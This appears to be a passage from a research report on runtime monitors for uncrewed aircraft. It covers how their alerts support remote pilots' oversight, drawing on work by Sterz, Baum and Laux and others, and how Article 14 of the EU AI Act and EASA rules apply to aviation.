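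Visibility is a bigger problem with several aircraft. In the printed specification, the monitor sends markers only to plots that the user can see. This saves data, but if each aircraft has its own plot and the supervisor is looking at aircraft A, a critical marker for aircraft B never reaches the screen, so the alert has to reach the supervisor by another route. The input stream that reports which plots are visible also shows when the supervisor last had B's plot open. The monitor could use this to list everything that had happened to B since then, which would be a good response to the findings of the interruption experiments.

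Baumeister and colleagues report that the displays helped them understand complicated situations quickly. They tried the displays on data from earlier RTLola projects and do not describe a test with pilots or other users. They also say that finding the best displays will take more research. Engineers have to write the display's streams by hand, because these are not generated automatically from the safety rules. Baumeister and colleagues mention automating much of this as future work.

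### Four ways to make alerts more useful

Graded warnings are one answer to the base-rate problem. The first monitor in the comparison above could silently change a marker's colour, and the last could sound an alarm. The supervisor would then hear an alarm about once in 22 shifts, and nearly half of the alarms would be real. The silent warnings would still cover 99% of hazards, although 10% of all hazards would not trigger the alarm. RLola's percentage p is a natural scale for grading, with a low value for the silent warning and a high one for the alarm. This argument is based only on calculation, and an experiment would have to show whether supervisors notice the silent warnings at all.

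A predicted time to breach helps a supervisor of several aircraft decide which problem to handle first, for example when one aircraft will reach its geofence in 15 seconds and another in two minutes. The Langley participants had difficulty with more than one problem at a time, which indirectly supports ranking problems this way. The VoloDrone's flight test showed that a countdown can reach the ground station, but not what a pilot does with it. The ranking should also include the possible harm, because an aircraft that will drift over an empty field in 15 seconds may matter less than one that will lose power over a town in a minute.

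Giving the reason for an alert can make a false alarm quicker to recognise. A message that GPS and the accelerometer disagree, together with the number of satellites in view, gives the supervisor more information than "position invalid". Baumeister and colleagues put a halo around a drone's estimated position when its GPS module failed and sent markers more often. R2U2's diagnosis goes further and ranks possible causes by probability. Both show that a monitor can supply reasons, but so far the only evidence that people benefit is the developers' own experience. A reason computed from a faulty sensor can also be convincing but wrong.

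The fourth option is to let the aircraft act first and inform the supervisor afterwards. This may be the only option that works for a hazard that leaves only a few seconds. The Wing trials are the best evidence for it, because pilots' workload stayed normal while they supervised up to 100 drones that handle most events themselves. But the trials did not compare these drones with less independent ones, so they cannot show how much of the result is due to the automation. Letting the aircraft act first also gives the supervisor less practice at intervening and more reason to rely on the system. If there is time, the aircraft could instead announce what it intends to do and wait a few seconds for an objection. The supervisor would then have a real choice, provided the announcement came early enough to understand.

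### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares supervisors who have a formal monitor with supervisors who do not. NASA and Wisk have the simulators for such an experiment. Each participant could supervise three aircraft, once with an ordinary display and once with a monitor's alerts added, in random order. The researchers would need to measure how soon participants notice a hazard, whether they respond correctly, what happens to the other two aircraft in the meantime, and how participants react to false alarms. A third condition with the same alerts from handwritten code would help separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of how engineers specified them. The specification method may well not matter to the supervisor, since the advantages of a formal specification, such as fewer mistakes, mostly arise before the flight.

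This experiment is difficult because real hazards are rare. At the illustrative rates, 100 one-hour sessions with three aircraft would contain about 0.3 hazards. Researchers therefore have to add many more, as in the Wing trials, where three crewed aircraft and a change in the weather appeared within an hour. Participants soon expect trouble and may trust an alert that they would ignore during routine work. Records from routine flights would provide better evidence about trust, because most of the alerts would be false and the supervisors would not be expecting a test.

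## Monitors as support for human oversight: the proposal and the law

The claim that monitors support human oversight will rest mainly on argument until researchers compare supervisors with and without a formal monitor. Whether that argument holds depends on what a person needs in order to oversee a system and how much of that a monitor's messages can provide.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

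Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when oversight is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows about the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to. This gives four conditions, shown here with examples for a remote pilot:

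| Condition | What the person needs | How a remote pilot could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | an action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | the radio link has failed |
| Epistemic access | enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | the display shows an old position |
| Self-control | the ability to choose an action and carry it through | the pilot has hardly slept |
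| Fitting intentions | the intention to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | the pilot ignores a fault to keep a delivery on time |

Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given situation demands. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need the power to disregard its ranking.

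The conditions rule out some arrangements that look like oversight. The group uses the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that does not work. By the same standard, the geofence warning in the earlier multirotor example is a pseudo-option, because it leaves the remote pilot 0.7 seconds to respond and no command can take effect in that time.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, is in a position to do so, and can thereby substantially reduce the risks AI creates. The four conditions do not include preparation, so a mechanic who happened to see a warning and knew how to land the drone might meet all four at that moment without being an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense.

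Baum and Laux's main distinction is between two causal roles, which they compare to a gate and a switch. A remote pilot is a gate if the aircraft lands only after the pilot approves the landing, and a switch if it lands by itself unless the pilot stops it. Baum and Laux argue that oversight belongs to the second role, because an overseer corrects a process that otherwise runs without them. A person who approves every landing without looking is necessary to the process but does not oversee it.

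The distinction also affects what happens after an alert. Suppose a monitor detects a low battery and proposes an emergency landing. If the pilot has to approve it and the link fails, the aircraft keeps flying until the battery is empty. If the aircraft lands after ten seconds unless the pilot objects, it still lands when the link fails, but the pilot can't stop an unnecessary landing after a false alert. The better choice depends on whether a missed landing or an unnecessary one is more dangerous at that point in the flight.

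People can also correct a system before or after the moment of danger. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency. It brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can shape its behaviour in advance by adjusting the braking thresholds. An engineer has the same kind of influence over a geofence with automatic braking when they draw the boundary for a particular operation, study the recordings and move the boundary for the next flight. If nobody can revise a limit while the aircraft is in service, Baum and Laux would class it as ordinary design.

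This gives specifications a role in human control besides producing alerts. But Baum and Laux do not count every such influence as oversight. The person still has to be prepared to monitor the operation and intervene, and be in a position to do so. An engineer who writes a specification and then moves to another project meets neither condition.

### From monitors to oversight

The argument for monitors has two premises and a modest conclusion:

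1. A person can oversee an aircraft effectively only if they learn of relevant deviations while they can still act.
2. If engineers can specify a deviation and the sensors can measure it, a monitor can often detect it and report it in time.
3. Monitors can therefore supply part of the epistemic access that effective oversight requires.

This argument is a reconstruction from different people's claims. Sterz and colleagues come closest to making all of it. They list runtime monitoring among the technical features that could influence oversight, citing the 2020 work on DLR's superARTIS helicopter, but they mention it in only one clause and do not include it in their overview of which factors promote which conditions. Torens and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on certification, write that an RTLola monitor notifies the user of a violation so that someone can correct the system's behaviour. This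 applies the second premise, but they do not connect it to an account of what makes a person an effective overseer.

The proposal is more explicit for algorithmic fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring tool that identifies the applicants whom an AI system has obviously assessed fairly, which leaves the person responsible with far fewer cases to review. They expect this to improve the person's epistemic access. The idea comes from work by Biewer and colleagues, most of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper on oversight.

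Such a tool has the same weakness as a silent monitor. If it clears 900 of 1,000 applicants, the person can study the other 100 but will probably never see an unfair decision among the 900. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation. They also point out that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. A geofence is much easier, since everyone can agree on whether a position lies inside it. On this point the argument is stronger for aircraft than for hiring, at least for properties that engineers can define by position, speed or time.

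The conclusion still needs another premise, that the person notices the report, understands it and believes it. It also assumes that the monitor does not weaken the person's other sources of knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote pilot without a monitor notices 60% of hazards in time. The specification covers a share s of all hazards. With the monitor, the pilot responds in time to 90% of the hazards it covers and to a share u of the rest, which makes

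0.9 · s + u · (1 − s)

of all hazards. If the specification covers half of them and the pilot stays as attentive as before, the total rises from 60% to 75%. The benefit would disappear only if u fell to 30%, which means that the pilot missed half of the uncovered hazards they would have noticed without the monitor. If the specification covers only a fifth of all hazards, the total rises to just 66%, and the benefit disappears once u falls to 52.5%. A narrow specification can therefore make oversight worse if it makes the pilot only a little less attentive.

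### A remote pilot who receives alerts

The argument concerns one of the four conditions, so an alert may leave the other three as they were.

A monitor gives the pilot no new control over the aircraft, but an early alert gives the pilot time to use the existing controls, and a monitor can check whether those controls work. DLR wrote a check that the autopilot switches off when the safety pilot takes over, and Volocopter checked its remote-control system's switchover to a backup. If such a check ran during the flight and reported a fault, the pilot would at least know that a command might have no effect, and could warn air traffic control.

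Epistemic access has several parts. Sterz and colleagues list what an overseer may need to know, and a monitor can help with some items much more than with others:

| What the pilot needs to know | What a monitor can contribute |
|---|---|
| what the aircraft is doing and what state it is in | flight phase, position, battery charge |
| which risks exist | the specified ones, for example a breach of the geofence in 12 seconds |
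| which interventions are possible | whether the radio link and the remote control work |
| what an intervention would lead to | a few figures, such as the descent rate needed to land in time |
| which outcome is best | very little |

A pilot's judgement matters most in the last two rows. A monitor can report that the aircraft will leave its permitted area in 12 seconds. To choose between turning left and landing, the pilot also needs to know that there is a school on the left and an empty car park below. Engineers could add maps of schools and car parks to the specification, but they could not add every fact that might matter.

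Monitors can help an overseer maintain self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which becomes ineffective if it is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An alert can bring the person's attention back, though only for hazards that the specification covers. They also count split-second reactions as self-controlled, such as slamming a stop button to save a worker from a robot. A pilot who responds instantly to an alarm can therefore be an effective overseer. But a reflex suits only alarms that nearly always call for the same action. With 99 false alarms for every real one, as in the previous section's illustration, reacting by reflex would mostly cause unnecessary interventions.

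A record of alerts can influence whether a pilot wants to reduce risks, which the alerts alone cannot do. Sterz and colleagues expect people who feel accountable to be more attentive, but they also warn that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding the system. A pilot who knows that the monitor logs every alert might likewise obey all of them, even obviously false ones, because following an alert is easier to defend than ignoring it. A pilot who also has to keep a fleet of air taxis on schedule may instead have an incentive to ignore alerts.

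The record also affects who is blamed after an accident. Suppose a supervisor is talking to a controller about one aircraft when a warning appears for another, which crashes 12 seconds later. Sterz and colleagues hold that the supervisor is morally responsible only if they had sufficient knowledge and could have acted on it. The log proves that the warning reached the screen, but it doesn't establish either condition. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi argues similarly that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. Monitors can reduce that problem by giving the person more time and information, but they can also hide it if investigators treat every logged alert as proof that the person could have prevented the accident.

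### When a monitor replaces the person

Torens and colleagues open their certification paper with a different idea, in which the monitor takes over part of the overseer's job. An air taxi without a pilot on board lacks what they call the last line of defence, so it needs another safety layer that matches, and preferably surpasses, the vigilance and responsiveness of human oversight. They propose run-time assurance as a way to build that layer.

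Their main example, however, keeps a pilot. It is a system that detects other aircraft and suggests how to avoid them, and its monitor checks position broadcasts against a second sensor. The monitor's result determines how much the system may do:

| Output of the system | Does the broadcast position need validation? |
|---|---|
| caution with a suggested manoeuvre | no |
| warning with guidance | yes |
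| automatic manoeuvre | yes |

If validation fails, the system can withhold warnings or limit its advice to vertical or horizontal manoeuvres. Torens and colleagues need no separate recovery function in this case, because a pilot in good visibility can do without some of the advice. The monitor protects the pilot from false warnings, but it also determines what the pilot sees. If the second sensor fails, a real aircraft may trigger only a caution. The display should show why it is only a caution, because a pilot who takes it to mean a minor danger would know less than one who saw the unvalidated position.

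The case for replacement is strongest when time is short. If a hazard leaves only three seconds to respond, even a well-trained remote pilot can hardly intervene, and requiring a human decision would increase the risk that oversight is supposed to reduce. A monitor also doesn't get bored, and one on board keeps working when the radio link fails. Staff costs, which led Wisk to plan for three aircraft per supervisor, are another reason.

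But an overseer contributes more than vigilance. A person may recognise a hazard that no rule covers, such as a crane, and can weigh consequences that the specification leaves out. If the monitor's input is wrong, an automatic response may turn a sensor fault into a crash, whereas a pilot with an independent view of the aircraft might notice the mistake.

Both arguments can be right about the same aircraft, because they concern different hazards. Let T be the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment when a response can still prevent harm. A monitor can support a person if

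T > t_detect + t_link + t_person

where the terms on the right are the times for detection, for transmission in both directions, and for the person to notice, understand and act. If T is shorter, the aircraft has to respond by itself, and people can exercise control only by setting its limits beforehand and reviewing its behaviour afterwards. With the times from the geofence example, the dividing line is seven seconds. If a supervisor of three aircraft needs 20 seconds instead of five, it moves to 22, and some hazards that a pilot could have handled now need an automatic response. The same monitor on the same aircraft can thus change from supporting a person to replacing one when the company changes its staffing.

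The formula leaves out a slower effect on the person's judgement. Baum and Laux describe a hospital system that monitors intensive-care patients and raises alerts. A clinician can override it, but after long use has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria. The clinician is still the overseer, but is no longer a fully independent check on the system. A remote pilot who judges every approach to a geofence by the monitor's countdown could develop the same habit, and would then have no reason to doubt a countdown based on a wrong position.

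Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for people whose independence is compromised because they both operate and oversee a system, and both would fit this case. The first is to show the person where their judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark, which on an aircraft could be a second position source in addition to the one the monitor uses. The second is to have different people check individual decisions, patterns across many decisions, and compliance with the rules. An offline monitor suits checking patterns across decisions, because someone who was not involved in the flights can run it over a month of recordings and find, for example, that pilots cancelled nine out of ten automatic landings.

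### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation that uses it.

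The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues relate the list to their conditions. The last column adds what a monitor on an aircraft could contribute:

| Overseers must be able to | Conditions involved | Possible contribution of a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | epistemic access | alerts about specified anomalies |
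| remain aware that they may rely on it too much | epistemic access, self-control | showing where two sensors disagree |
| interpret its output correctly | epistemic access | a note that a neural network is outside its training conditions |
| disregard, override or reverse its output | causal power, self-control | an alert that arrives while this is still possible |
| intervene, or stop it in a safe state | causal power, self-control | a check that the stop command works |

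Monitors fit the first row best, since their purpose is to detect anomalies. In the second row, a monitor may do harm as well as good, because people can come to rely too much on the monitor itself.

Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. It includes items as concrete as a stop button and as vague as understanding a system's limits, and it mentions only one of many psychological biases. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. DLR's monitor for the landing-site network would help with the input, because it checks whether the camera images resemble those in the training data.

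Langer and colleagues consider two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but it does not show that the overseer would press the button in time. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers watch the system for a set period and record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Such experiments are expensive, and their results may not hold in another context or after a software update. A monitor makes it tempting to rely on the checklist, because "the system alerts the remote pilot to anomalies" is easy to tick off. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

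### Why Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft

An AI system that is a safety component of a product counts as high-risk if EU law listed in the Act's Annex I covers the product and requires an independent body to assess it. For products covered by Section A of the annex, such as medical devices, Article 14 is due to apply directly from 2 August 2028. Section B includes the EU's aviation regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of uncrewed aircraft and their remote-control equipment.

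Only a small part of the Act applies to Section B products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 14 unchanged but rewrote Article 2(2), which lists the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in these products. The list consists of the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the law for the product has integrated the Act's requirements. The list does not include Article 14 or the penalties in Article 99.

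The requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the aviation regulation, under which the European Commission adopts detailed rules, including the drone regulation that sets out the specific category. When the Commission adopts such rules for AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The 2026 amendment adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, as a technical correction to complete the coverage. Both the original duty and the additions have applied since 27 July 2026.

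The duty binds the Commission when it writes rules, but does not bind drone manufacturers or remote pilots until those rules exist. It also leaves the Commission considerable freedom, because the amending regulation's preamble refers to the technical and regulatory features of civil aviation and rules out interference with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

The same amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 will not apply directly to AI-controlled machines either. But for machinery, the European Union requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements that reflect those of the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no such deadline, and the Act's requirements need only be "taken into account", which is a weaker standard than "reflected".

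The amended definition of a safety component also affects which parts of an aircraft these rules may cover. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A neural network that looks for people on a landing site meets both tests. A stream-based monitor also has a safety purpose, but the Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. The monitor is a fixed set of equations written by engineers, so it probably does not count as an AI system. If future aviation rules adopt Article 14's requirements, they would therefore apply to the network, and the monitor could be one of the measures that help people oversee it.

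Article 60a of the AI Act lets EU member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, to check the systems against Articles 8 to 15. The developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. A country could use this framework for the kind of experiment Langer and colleagues describe, with remote pilots overseeing real aircraft and researchers measuring whether the pilots notice faults in time.

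### Intervention under EASA's rules

Torens and colleagues described in 2024 how EASA's design requirements rise with the six risk levels of the specific category. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, which is an authority's approval of the design. EASA recommends the same technical basis for levels III and IV. In a proposal for level IV, EASA indicated that a function whose failure would directly lead to loss of control must meet level C of the software standard DO-178C. These requirements depend on the consequences of failure, and having a capable person on the ground does not automatically relax them.

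EASA's guidance accepts some highly automated operations in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, whereas Article 14's list includes the ability to intervene or to stop the system in a safe state. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" makes it possible to reconcile the two, but the Commission will have to decide how much latitude the phrase gives when it writes rules for AI on aircraft. It will also have to define stopping in flight, since a multirotor can hover until its battery runs low but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at all.

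Yi proposes that regulators and companies define in advance which decisions an aircraft may make alone, which ones a person must confirm, and which emergency decisions it may make alone if someone reviews them afterwards. During flight, a monitor could apply the limits for each kind of decision and record every handover between the aircraft and the person. Under this scheme, if an emergency landing had to begin within three seconds, the remote pilot would review it afterwards. Whether that satisfies a requirement modelled on Article 14 depends on whether reviewing one landing to change the next counts as intervening.
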